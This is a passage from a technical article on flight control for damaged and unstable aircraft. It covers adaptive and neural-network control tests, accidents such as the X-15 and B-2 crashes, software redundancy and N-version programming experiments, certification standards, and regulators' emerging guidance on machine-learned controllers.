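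Between December 1989 and April 1990, NASA and the US Air Force tested this approach on an F-15 fighter. It depended on the surplus control power that fighters carry for hard manoeuvres, according to *Flight demonstration of a self repairing flight control system* (Urnes, Stewart and Eslinger, 1990). One program on the aircraft checked for unexpected accelerations, another estimated how much effect the damaged surface still had, and a third, the mixer, adjusted the commands to the other surfaces.

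Tomayko's *The Story of Self-Repairing Flight Control Systems* gives the results of the 25 flights. The software simulated damage to the right stabilator, one of the F-15's two all-moving tail surfaces, including the loss of 50%, 80% or all of it. It detected only 61% of the failures. On the Cooper-Harper scale, where lower numbers are better, pilots rated the undamaged aircraft 2 on average, the impaired aircraft between 4 and 7, and the reconfigured aircraft 4 or 5. Reconfiguration therefore helped most when the damage was worst and hardly at all when it was mild.

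The research computer updated its commands 20 times a second, while engineers preferred 80, and the extra delay made the nose bob when pilots tried to track a target. In earlier simulator trials, pilots had lost control because they did not know the limits of the reconfigured aircraft, so engineers added a box to the head-up display to mark the manoeuvres that were still safe.

The method failed when Boeing's engineers tried it in simulation on a damaged airframe, using wind-tunnel data for an F-15 with part of a wing missing. It worked by recalculating B, but losing part of a wing also changes A.

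Operational aircraft have since used reconfiguration. Tomayko reports that a stabilator failed on an F/A-18E/F, a later naval fighter, during a low, fast pass at a US Navy test site, and that the control system used the other surfaces well enough for the pilot to land. His source was James Urnes, the Boeing engineer who had led the manufacturer's work on the F-15 system, so the account is not independent.

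### Neural-network control on the F-15

NASA's next approach was to correct for damage without trying to identify it. The control law on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 with canards, compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal aircraft stored in the computer. A neural network, in this case a simple weighted sum of signals, added corrections to the commands. When the difference between the two responses exceeded a set threshold, or dead zone, the computer adjusted the weights until the difference shrank.

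*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which the computers froze the left stabilator. Pulling the stick then produced half the normal pitching moment, and the aircraft rolled faster than it pitched. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, which is mainly a pitch task, and rated how well they could hold position.

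| Condition | Pilot A | Pilot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No failure | 2 | 2 |
| Frozen stabilator, no adaptation | 5 on the first attempt, 3 afterwards | 3 to 4 |
| Frozen stabilator, with adaptation | 2 to 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 to 7 in roll |

Pilot A's rating improved by two points on his second attempt, with no help from the network. Both pilots had begun to push the stick diagonally, apparently without realising it, which cancelled much of the unwanted roll. The engineers had expected the failure to leave the network plenty to improve, but found the ratings "disappointingly benign".

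In one flight the network reduced the roll caused by pitch commands by about 30%, and pilot A said that the aircraft felt more responsive. Pilot B, however, experienced a new pilot-induced oscillation in roll. The network had added a path from the roll commands to the pitch surfaces, which reduced one kind of coupling but distorted the roll response. Another weight could have corrected the distortion, but the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation, so the computer never adjusted that weight. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond to the error, at the risk of it also reacting to every small disturbance.

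Bosworth reports a second experiment on the same aircraft that addressed instability more directly. The canards normally moved with angle of attack in a way that left the aircraft neutrally stable. By changing that movement, the engineers could make the aircraft less stable in steps. At one setting, adaptation raised the phase margin from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees. It also improved the low-frequency gain margin, so that it would have taken a drop in gain of about 44%, rather than 18%, to make the aircraft unstable.

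Tolerance to delay improved less. The adapted loop made corrections about twice as fast, so its 46 degrees of phase margin let it tolerate only about 0.21 seconds of extra delay, compared with 0.15 before.

The weights, however, kept changing with each new manoeuvre. When the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick at steadily increasing frequency, the gain rose again. The aircraft then followed the ideal response more closely, but it had less margin at high frequencies, where the structure can start to vibrate. The computer measured only tracking errors, so it could not detect this loss of margin.

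The most unstable aircraft in these programmes was the X-36, a remotely piloted, tailless research aircraft built at 28% scale. It was unstable in both pitch and yaw. According to NASA, it made two flights in December 1998 with adaptive software sponsored by the US Air Force, and the software compensated correctly for each of several simulated control-surface failures. The adaptive software ran together with the original control laws, so the results may not be due to it alone. Two flights are a small sample, but they show that reconfiguration is possible on an airframe that could not have flown without augmentation.

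### The X-15 accident

In the X-15 accident of 1967, an adaptive control system made the wrong adjustment. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to have much effect. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive system, the MH-96, which raised its own gain until the tail surfaces started a small, steady oscillation, then lowered the gain slightly. This let the system keep the gain close to the highest workable value as the air density changed, without measuring the density.

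On 15 November 1967 Michael Adams flew an X-15 to 266,000 feet. During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls. The aircraft's heading drifted, Adams probably misread an instrument, and the X-15 went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He came out of the spin at around 118,000 feet, in a steep dive.

The control loop then began a larger oscillation, with the tail surfaces moving at their maximum rate. The MH-96 should have reduced its gain, but the oscillation prevented this. Over the next 50,000 feet or so of the dive, the dynamic pressure rose about eightfold, so each degree of tail movement had far more effect. The pitching grew until it produced more than 15 g in both directions, and the aircraft broke up at a little over 60,000 feet, killing Adams.

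The accident board attributed the spin mainly to distraction, misread instruments and possible vertigo. The adaptive system did not cause the spin, but it probably deprived Adams of the chance to recover. It treated a small oscillation as a sign that the gain was high enough, which became misleading once the control surfaces reached their maximum rate. The NF-15B's roll oscillation was much milder but had a related cause, since the errors that should have prompted a correction never reached the part of the software that made it. Such cases are one reason learning controllers are hard to approve for routine use.

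### Flying on engine thrust alone

An aircraft that loses all its control surfaces may still have working engines. In a stable aircraft, adding thrust on both sides mostly makes it climb, because its stability holds the angle of attack and therefore the speed roughly constant. More thrust on one side swings the nose sideways, and the sideslip then makes the aircraft roll.

The response is slow, and the aircraft tends to enter a phugoid, a long oscillation in which it trades height for speed and back again. The period is roughly

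T ≈ √2 · π · V / g

which is about 50 seconds at 215 knots. A pilot has plenty of time to react to a motion this slow but has to anticipate it, because the engines take several seconds to respond and the flight path takes longer.

*Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) describes NASA's tests of manual thrust control in simulators and in aircraft from light twins to large airliners. Pilots could keep every type under rough control, holding the flight path and direction to within a few degrees, but a safe runway landing was extremely difficult in all of them.

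The engineers therefore had a computer control the throttles. The pilot selected a flight path and a direction, and the computer adjusted the thrust, using sensor readings to damp the oscillations. They first tried the system on an F-15, built by McDonnell Douglas, where many senior engineers doubted that anyone could land a fighter this way. In a 1990 trial with manual throttle control, the nose had dropped and the pilot could not raise it. The test pilot Gordon Fullerton disliked giving commands through the stick and asked for two thumbwheels instead. Tomayko credits the thumbwheels with eliminating pilot-induced oscillation. *Flight testing a propulsion-controlled aircraft emergency flight control system* reports that in 1993 a pilot used the system to recover from a severe upset, descend and land.

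Fullerton landed an MD-11, a three-engined airliner, on 29 August 1995. He gave his commands through the ordinary autopilot knobs, according to Warwick, an aviation journalist. The system needed only new software in existing computers. In more than 25 hours of tests, the aircraft made three landings without the normal flight controls, and in some of them it followed the runway's radio beam with no pilot input. The crew also tested the system at altitude with all three hydraulic systems switched off, and 16 pilots took part in demonstration flights.

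Thrust alone would be of little use for controlling a very unstable aircraft. If the engines took two seconds to respond, proportional feedback could stabilize the aircraft only if disturbances took at least 1.4 seconds to double, even with a computer controlling the throttles. Every aircraft that NASA flew using thrust alone was stable enough to give the engines time to respond.

### Emergencies flown by people

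Crews have also had to fly badly damaged aircraft without any such system. Burcham and colleagues report that more than 1,200 people died in crashes of Boeing 747, DC-10 and C-5A aircraft that had lost major flight controls. The best-known successes come from the same small group of emergencies, so they are poor evidence of how often crews succeed.

| Emergency | What failed | Time until landing or crash | Outcome |
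| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israeli F-15, 1983 | Almost all of the right wing | Under 5 minutes | Both crew survived |
| Japan Airlines 123, Boeing 747, 1985 | All hydraulics and most of the fin | 32 minutes | 520 of 524 people died |
| United 232, DC-10, 1989 | All hydraulics | 44 minutes | 112 of 296 people died |
| DHL Airbus A300, 2003 | All hydraulics, with the left wing on fire | Under half an hour | All three crew survived |

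The Israeli F-15 lost a wing when it collided with another aircraft in a training exercise. According to Tomayko, it rolled into a spiralling dive, and the instructor in the back seat told the pilot to eject. The pilot instead added power and full left rudder, and regained control. When he slowed to 260 knots for the landing, the aircraft began to spin again, so he used the afterburners to recover and touched down at 250 knots, about twice the usual speed. The arresting hook tore off, and the aircraft stopped ten metres from the emergency net. The pilot did not know the wing was missing until he stood up.

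McDonnell Douglas later put a model of the aircraft in a wind tunnel and sawed off successive pieces of the wing. At high speed the fuselage produced enough lift to make up for much of the lift lost with the wing. The engineers calculated that the aircraft stayed controllable only near one flight condition, within 20 knots of its speed and 20 degrees of its angle of attack, and were amazed that the pilot had found it.

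He had help because the F-15 of that time was a stable design with mechanical controls and an electronic augmentation system, and its large tail surfaces still worked. His success shows that a person can find a narrow range of controllable flight within minutes if the aircraft then holds itself steady, but not that he could have done so in an aircraft that diverged in a fraction of a second.

On United 232, the fan disc of the tail engine broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. Captain Al Haynes and his crew steered the aircraft with the two remaining engines, helped by Denny Fitch, an off-duty instructor who worked the throttles. The aircraft kept turning to the right and pitching slowly up and down. They reached the runway at Sioux City but came down at more than 1,600 feet a minute, or about 27 feet a second. The MD-11 programme regarded 10 feet a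 second as the limit for a survivable landing. The right wingtip hit the ground and the aircraft broke up. After other pilots flew the emergency in a simulator, investigators concluded that training could not have made a safe landing likely.

The DHL crew were climbing out of Baghdad on 22 November 2003 when a missile hit the left wing. They spent about ten minutes learning how the aircraft responded to thrust, lowered the landing gear, which helped slow and steady it, and abandoned their first approach because they were too high. They landed on the second approach and ran off the side of the runway. Aviation Today's *Safety Throttles Only Aircraft Control* (2004) argues that NASA's software would have made their task easier, because it makes a runway landing possible, not just a controllable descent. Defense Daily's *System Enables Safe Landings with Total Failure of Normal Flight Controls*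 says that the attack increased interest in the software, but airlines did not adopt it.

All three airliners had stable airframes, though the 747 had lost much of its directional stability along with its fin. With the trim frozen, each tended to return to a particular speed, so the crews had to control slow oscillations rather than stop a fast divergence. In an aircraft whose pitch error doubled every second, the same failure would have left the crew no time to learn to fly with the throttles.

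### Damage tolerance on the B-2 and F-35

The B-2 and F-35 need computer augmentation even when undamaged, though people sometimes cite damage tolerance as a reason for it. The emergencies above show that a stable aircraft can, at least occasionally, survive serious damage without any computer control. In the B-2 and F-35, damage gives the computers more to do and may use up control power that a more stable aircraft would not have needed.

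More is public about the F-35. Lockheed Martin's engineers have described a control law that uses an onboard model of the aircraft to calculate the turning moments it needs and then shares them among the surfaces, much as in the worked example. The main control surfaces have self-contained, electrically powered hydraulic actuators, so a break in shared hydraulic pipes could not disable them all as it did on United 232. The Pentagon's testing office has reported live-fire tests on an aircraft on the ground, in which the flight computers and electrical supplies reconfigured themselves after damage. These tests are good evidence that the computers can survive some hits, but they do not show how the aircraft would fly with a missing tail or wing. The F-35 has only one engine, so its pilot could not steer with unequal thrust.

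Nothing comparable seems to be public for the B-2. The control law that Britt and colleagues describe already divides the work among several elevons, as reallocation requires. The four redundant computer channels protect against computer failures but not against the loss of an elevon. Losing one would reduce both pitch and roll control, and the B-2 has no tailplane to take over. Whether the remaining surfaces could stabilise the aircraft would depend on how much control power they had to spare at that speed and loading, which the published work does not give.

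## How flight control software is shown to be safe

An aircraft can use its other control surfaces to make up for a broken one only while its computers are running. On an aircraft as unstable as the X-29, losing all the computers would probably be fatal. Designers of unstable aircraft therefore need computers that almost never fail, and regulators need good reason to believe that the computers are that reliable. A single flight computer might fail once in 10,000 hours, which is far too often, so designers fit several.

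### Channels, voting and self-checking pairs

A channel is a set of equipment that can do the whole job alone, from reading the sensors to commanding the actuators. With three channels, a voter compares the results and rejects the one that disagrees with the other two. If one gyroscope has failed, the channels might report pitch rates of 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees per second. The average, 4.4, is badly wrong, but the middle value, 2.1, is accurate and would be the same if the faulty channel reported 900. Taking the middle value masks the fault even before the system has identified it.

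If one of three channels disagrees with the others for several cycles, the voter switches it off. If the remaining two later disagree, there is no majority. A fourth channel lets the system survive two failures in succession.

In a self-checking pair, two computers calculate the same command and compare their answers. If the answers differ by more than a set threshold, the pair disconnects itself and another pair takes over. The comparison can't show which computer was wrong, but this doesn't matter because both are disconnected. The threshold is a compromise, since a tight one disconnects healthy computers over ordinary sensor noise and a loose one misses small errors.

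Handing over also takes time, which matters more in an unstable aircraft. During a takeover lasting a tenth of a second, a disturbance grows by a factor of 1.8 on an aircraft with a growth rate of 6 per second. On an aircraft whose errors double every six seconds, a disturbance grows by only 12% even if the takeover lasts a full second.

Neither arrangement helps if every computer contains the same mistake. Identical programs given identical inputs produce the same wrong answer, and the voter passes it because all the channels agree. Designers therefore use dissimilar hardware, dissimilar software, or both. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, the Space Shuttle had four computers with the same software and a fifth running a different program, while the Airbus A320 has five dissimilar computers with four software packages.

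### The Boeing 777 and the F-16

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three "lanes" that perform identical calculations. According to FlightGlobal, each lane has its own microprocessors, data-bus interface and power supply. If a lane fails, only that lane shuts down, and the computer continues with the other two. A second failure in the same computer shuts the whole computer down. This spare capacity lets airlines operate a 777 indefinitely with one of its nine lanes failed, for some days with two failed in different computers, and for a short period with a whole computer out of action.

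The three lanes use different processors, so a design flaw in one type should not affect them all. *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005), a patent application by a Boeing engineer, applies the same idea to a self-checking pair. Each channel has two lanes with different processors and compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. A flaw in either lane's processor or compiler makes the channel stop rather than issue a wrong command.

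The 777's lanes share their source code. Boeing originally planned for separate teams to write it, but the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing no longer considered their work independent.

The 777 can also fall back from its normal mode to two simpler ones, secondary and direct, according to B777 Wiki's *Primary Flight Computers (PFC)*. In direct mode, the pilot's commands reach the control surfaces without going through the primary flight computers. This is an acceptable last resort because a pilot can fly the 777's airframe without them.

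The F-16 fighter is unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds and has no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. Later versions have a digital flight computer with four channels. If errors disable the main program, a digital backup takes over with a smaller set of control laws that still stabilise the aircraft. The backup runs on the same processors, so it protects against a mistake in the main program but not against a flaw in the processors.

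### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Civil regulators classify failures by their consequences. They call a failure catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft, and they require its probability to be below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. *Overcoming the DO-254 DAL A Challenge* (2023), a set of slides from the flight computer maker Curtiss-Wright, lists fly-by-wire, flight control computers and air data systems among the equipment that has to meet this target.

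Regulators derived the target from accident records. At the time, airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one to occur at most once in a billion hours. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

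A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 4,000 hours a year, takes 250 years to accumulate a billion flight hours. A catastrophic failure that occurs at the permitted rate of once per billion hours would therefore probably never happen in the fleet's lifetime. If the aircraft had a hundred different possible failures of this kind, each occurring at that rate, the fleet would have an accident every two and a half years on average.

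### Why testing cannot confirm the figure

A single copy of a flight control system, running day and night, would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Even that would be too little testing to confirm the target of one failure per billion hours, because a system that met the target exactly would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in that time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the target, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years.

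Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, then examined ways around it. They used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, ten copies running in parallel would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

Statistical models of how software improves as programmers fix it do not remove the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. To meet their target, a flight computer that reads its sensors ten times a second has to fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. If the program kept improving at the same pace, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach that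 rate, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Faster testing helps more now than it did when Butler and Finelli wrote. A thousand processors, each running the software a thousand times faster than real time, would complete a billion simulated hours in six weeks. Butler and Finelli expected testing to be slower than real time in many cases, because testers also have to work out whether each answer is correct. Speed also does not make the simulated inputs realistic, so a simulator would not reveal a mistake that appears only with a combination of icing, sensor damage and pilot inputs that its designers left out.

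Some specialists are less pessimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest". Neither position implies that ordinary testing can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion.

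### Common causes

Engineers can calculate a very low failure rate for redundant hardware by testing each part separately and multiplying the failure probabilities. This is valid only if the parts fail independently. The table shows how often every channel fails in the same hour if each fails once in 10,000 hours.

| Number of channels | All failures independent | 1% of failures share a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
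| 1 | once in 10,000 hours | once in 10,000 hours |
| 2 | once in 100 million hours | once in a million hours |
| 3 | once in a trillion hours | once in a million hours |
| 4 | once in 10,000 trillion hours | once in a million hours |

If 1% of channel failures have a shared cause, three channels miss the civil target by a factor of a thousand, and adding more channels does not help. To meet the target, no more than one channel failure in 100,000 could have a shared cause. Engineers would find this very hard to demonstrate because they would have to observe hundreds of thousands of failures.

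Curtiss-Wright's slides list lightning, electromagnetic interference, fire, explosion, and software and hardware bugs as causes that can make several channels fail together. Designers can keep the channels in different parts of the aircraft, shield the wiring and give each channel its own power supply. These measures don't protect against a wrong sensor reading that reaches every channel, which has led to several accidents, or a mistake in shared software.

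Software needs its own solution because it does not wear out. A program fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, and every copy then fails together. One remedy, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write separate versions and have the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculated that if three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently, and run once a second, two of them will fail together about once in 90 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the voted system could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

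They also showed how testing could lead engineers to wrongly assume that versions fail independently. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably include no joint failures, so the engineers might assume independence and claim a joint failure rate a thousand times lower than the real one.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

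Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, received the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to examine a set of radar reflections, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote their programs separately in Pascal, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted.

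They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such inputs, according to a recalculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

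The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, including the one by the student with the most experience of real-time systems.

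Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that programs fail independently only for the one problem they tested, and left open whether the result extended to others. Voting still reduced failures. Across all possible groups of three programs, it cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about one per million.

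### Criticisms and repeat experiments

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students. They blamed the shared failures on the programmers' lack of a strict development method and on an acceptance test they considered too short. In their own study, programmers wrote six versions in six languages and removed 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical.

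*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause two programs to fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no test of independence in the UCLA study. A NASA team that included Kelly, one of the critics, later ran the statistical test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics could still be right that better methods would reduce shared failures, but they had no data to show it.

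Another dispute was over what counts as failure. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voted system fails only if a majority gives the same wrong answer, since otherwise it can recognise the disagreement and stop. This definition is reasonable for the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, where two dissimilar programs disconnect the system if they disagree and the crew can land without it. It does not suit the flight control system of an unstable aircraft, because the crew cannot land without that system.

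Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs, have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of those 48 versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are nearly in line, the circle through them is far larger.

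| Experiment | Programs | Average failures per million inputs | After voting in threes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight and Leveson, students | 27 | 700 | 40 |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Ron and colleagues, coding agents | 48 | 387 | 131 |

The last row overstates the benefit of voting. One program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the average of 387, and voting removed most of its errors. The worst groups of three were those that shared the circle mistake, and they failed 419 times or slightly fewer.

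Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same on 224 smaller, contest-style problems unrelated to flight control. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and under 30% when the same model had written all three. In all these experiments voting helped, but by much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

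### What engineers show instead

Regulators ask for evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software, rather than a measured failure rate. The usual standard, DO-178C, has five levels of rigour, and Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and people who did not do the work must verify much of it.

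Level A tests must also at least show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might apply if the aircraft is both on the ground and slow, or if a test switch is on. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough.

Engineers can also analyse the program without running it. Airbus has used a tool called Astrée to prove that flight control code cannot divide by zero or produce a number too large for the computer to store, for any inputs within a stated range. Engineers know the control law's gains at every flight condition, so they can also analyse it with the calculations that Stein and Grauer made for the X-29.

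None of this shows that the probability of a catastrophic failure is as low as one in a billion. The standard rests on the judgement that software developed this way is unlikely to contain a catastrophic mistake. The checks it calls for mainly compare the code with its requirements, so code that correctly implements a mistaken requirement can pass every test.

### Learned controllers and the X-62A

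A neural network doesn't fit this process well. A handful of tests can cover all of its code, which is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition. But its behavior depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, which are set by training rather than by a programmer following a requirement.

Any fixed gain between 6 and about 75 per second stabilizes the violently unstable aircraft described earlier, and one calculation shows this for errors of every size until the control surfaces reach their limits. A neural network can have a gain of 20 almost everywhere but a gain of 5 for errors between three and four degrees at one particular speed, and errors in that range would grow instead of shrinking. Engineers can calculate the network's gain at any one point, but to find this flaw they would need either a proof covering the whole range or a lucky choice of test point.

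Learned controllers have flown a fighter in tests. The X-62A is a modified F-16, formerly called VISTA, on which Lockheed tested the F-22's revised control laws. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew it 21 times with AI agents that had learned by trial and error in simulation, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. Pilots on board could take over at any time, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

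The agents did the pilot's job of choosing manoeuvres, while conventional control laws turned their commands into surface movements and kept the aircraft stable. The flights are good evidence that a learned controller can pilot a fighter under supervision, but not that one could safely replace those control laws. NASA's neural-network tests on the F-15 came closer to such a replacement, with mixed results.

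### A simpler monitor

When engineers can't fully analyse a controller, they can limit the harm it could do by adding a run-time monitor, a simple program that checks the aircraft's state many times a second. If the aircraft nears a set limit, the monitor disconnects the complex controller and hands control to a simpler one that engineers have verified in the usual way. They then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller to the highest standard.

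The limit has to leave enough room for recovery. Suppose that the complex controller fails in the worst way and moves the surfaces fully in the wrong direction. Let T be the time from the aircraft crossing the limit to the backup's first correction taking effect, and suppose again that full control can just hold a 10-degree error. For a first-order divergence with growth rate p, the monitor must act before the error exceeds

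10 × (2e^(−pT) − 1) degrees

A monitor has far more freedom when the aircraft is only mildly unstable. With a T of 0.07 seconds, the limit is about 9 degrees for an aircraft whose errors double every second, but only 3 degrees for one whose errors grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. When T equals the doubling time, the limit is zero and no monitor can help.

If the limit is as tight as 3 degrees, gusts and hard manoeuvres would often take the more unstable aircraft past it, and the monitor would disconnect a controller that was working properly. Unless designers give the monitor separate sensors, it also uses the same sensors as the controller it is checking, so a false reading would again be a common cause of failure in both.

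### European and US guidance on machine learning

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has published proposals for rules on AI in aviation but has not finished the rules. EASA (2026) summarised the proposals for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators. The paper divides AI into four levels. Level 0 systems only gather and analyse information, Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention.

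EASA's first formal proposal, in November 2025, set out specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that it says extends its technical guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that suits controllers.

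A learned control law for a very unstable aircraft would probably belong at Level 3, whatever the pilot's official role, because nobody can oversee corrections to an error that doubles in 0.12 seconds. EASA's paper notes more generally that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that people may trust a system too much or too little. It says that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down its requirements, as they do for conventional software. They also have to show that the training data are representative and that the system works on cases outside those data.

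The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the roadmap separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. The FAA warned that adaptation could make a system less safe than it was when approved. The X-15 accident shows how adjustment in flight can go wrong. A fixed network is at least the same program on every flight, so engineers can repeat a test and get the same result.

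The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on its machine learning research states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency has not yet settled on a replacement. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport department's library, reviews the available verification methods. It lists autonomous flight control among the promising uses of machine learning, but describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

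## Accidents involving flight control computers

In most of the accidents described here, the flight control software met its requirements. The computers kept running and the surfaces moved as commanded, but the control law was using false data or operating in a situation its designers had not planned for.

In four of the accidents, the US Air Force lost an aircraft that needs automatic stabilisation: a B-2 in 2008 and F-35As in 2020, 2022 and 2025. All five people on board ejected and survived.

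### Moist sensors on a B-2

The B-2 measures air pressure through 24 sensors in its skin, and its computers use the pressures to calculate airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. Maintainers recalibrate the sensors when their readings disagree. Major General Floyd Carpenter, who led the investigation into the Guam crash, compared recalibration to resetting scales to zero, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash*.

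During a 2006 B-2 deployment to Guam, which is humid, maintainers found moisture in some sensors. The contractor's engineers recommended drying the sensors before calibration by switching on the pitot heat, an internal heater meant for use in flight. This worked, but nobody added it to the written procedure. *The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a NASA safety briefing on the accident, reports that only some technicians learned the technique.

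The aircraft crashed on 23 February 2008. The sequence began an hour before take-off:

1. At 9:30 the crew saw an error message asking for an air data calibration. Maintainers followed the published procedure, without the heater, and recalibrated three moist sensors. The message went away because the calibration now suited 3 moist sensors and 21 dry ones.
2. At 10:29 the crew taxied out and switched on the heater, as their checklist required. The three sensors dried, which made their new calibration wrong. The altimeter now read 136 feet too high, but no sign beside the runway gave the airfield's elevation for comparison.
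3. During the take-off run, a yellow air data caution light came on. The airspeed indicator already showed more than 100 knots, the B-2's speed for deciding whether to continue, and the light went out after several seconds. The crew carried on.
4. The aircraft left the ground at 10:30:49, flying 12 knots slower than its instruments showed. The computers calculated a negative angle of attack and pitched the nose up 30 degrees.
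5. The B-2 stalled. The crew ejected as the left wingtip touched the ground, 17 seconds after lift-off.

The pressure error was small. An altimeter that reads 136 feet too high is receiving a pressure about 5 hectopascals too low, an error of about 0.5% of atmospheric pressure. Airspeed is calculated from the difference between the pressure of the oncoming air and that of the undisturbed air. If the measured pressure of the undisturbed air is 5 hectopascals too low, a true speed of 130 knots reads as about 141. One pressure error could therefore explain both the altitude and airspeed errors.

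The calculated angle of attack depends on pressure differences between sensors at different places on the aircraft. At 130 knots the oncoming air adds only about 27 hectopascals of pressure, so an error of 5 hectopascals could shift the calculated angle by a few degrees, enough to turn a small positive angle into a negative one. At 400 knots the same error would have about a tenth of the effect.

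According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem*, the three bad sensors disagreed with the other 21. A simple vote would not have resolved the disagreement, because each sensor measures the pressure at a different spot on the skin. The four computer channels gave no protection either, since they all received the same air data.

A negative angle of attack close to the ground normally means that the aircraft is heading into the runway, so the control law should raise the nose. In the B-2 accident, the computers wrongly detected a dive during takeoff. The Air Force's official account, in SpaceWar's *B-2 Accident Report Released* (2008), describes the result as an "uncommanded 30 degree nose-high pitch-up".

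Carpenter called the accident a procedural error and did not blame the pilots or the technicians. He said the Air Force could probably have avoided it by spreading knowledge of the drying technique, according to AviationPros' *Air Force* (2008). O'Connor and Lloyd explain why that knowledge had not spread. Crews usually found the calibration message shortly before a flight, and maintainers documented such hurried work in less detail than scheduled work. Most people also thought the calibration affected only the altimeter. To understand the danger, the investigators had to consult design engineers who had left the programme more than ten years earlier.

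The Air Force now requires maintainers to switch on the heaters before any calibration.

### Wake turbulence at Hill

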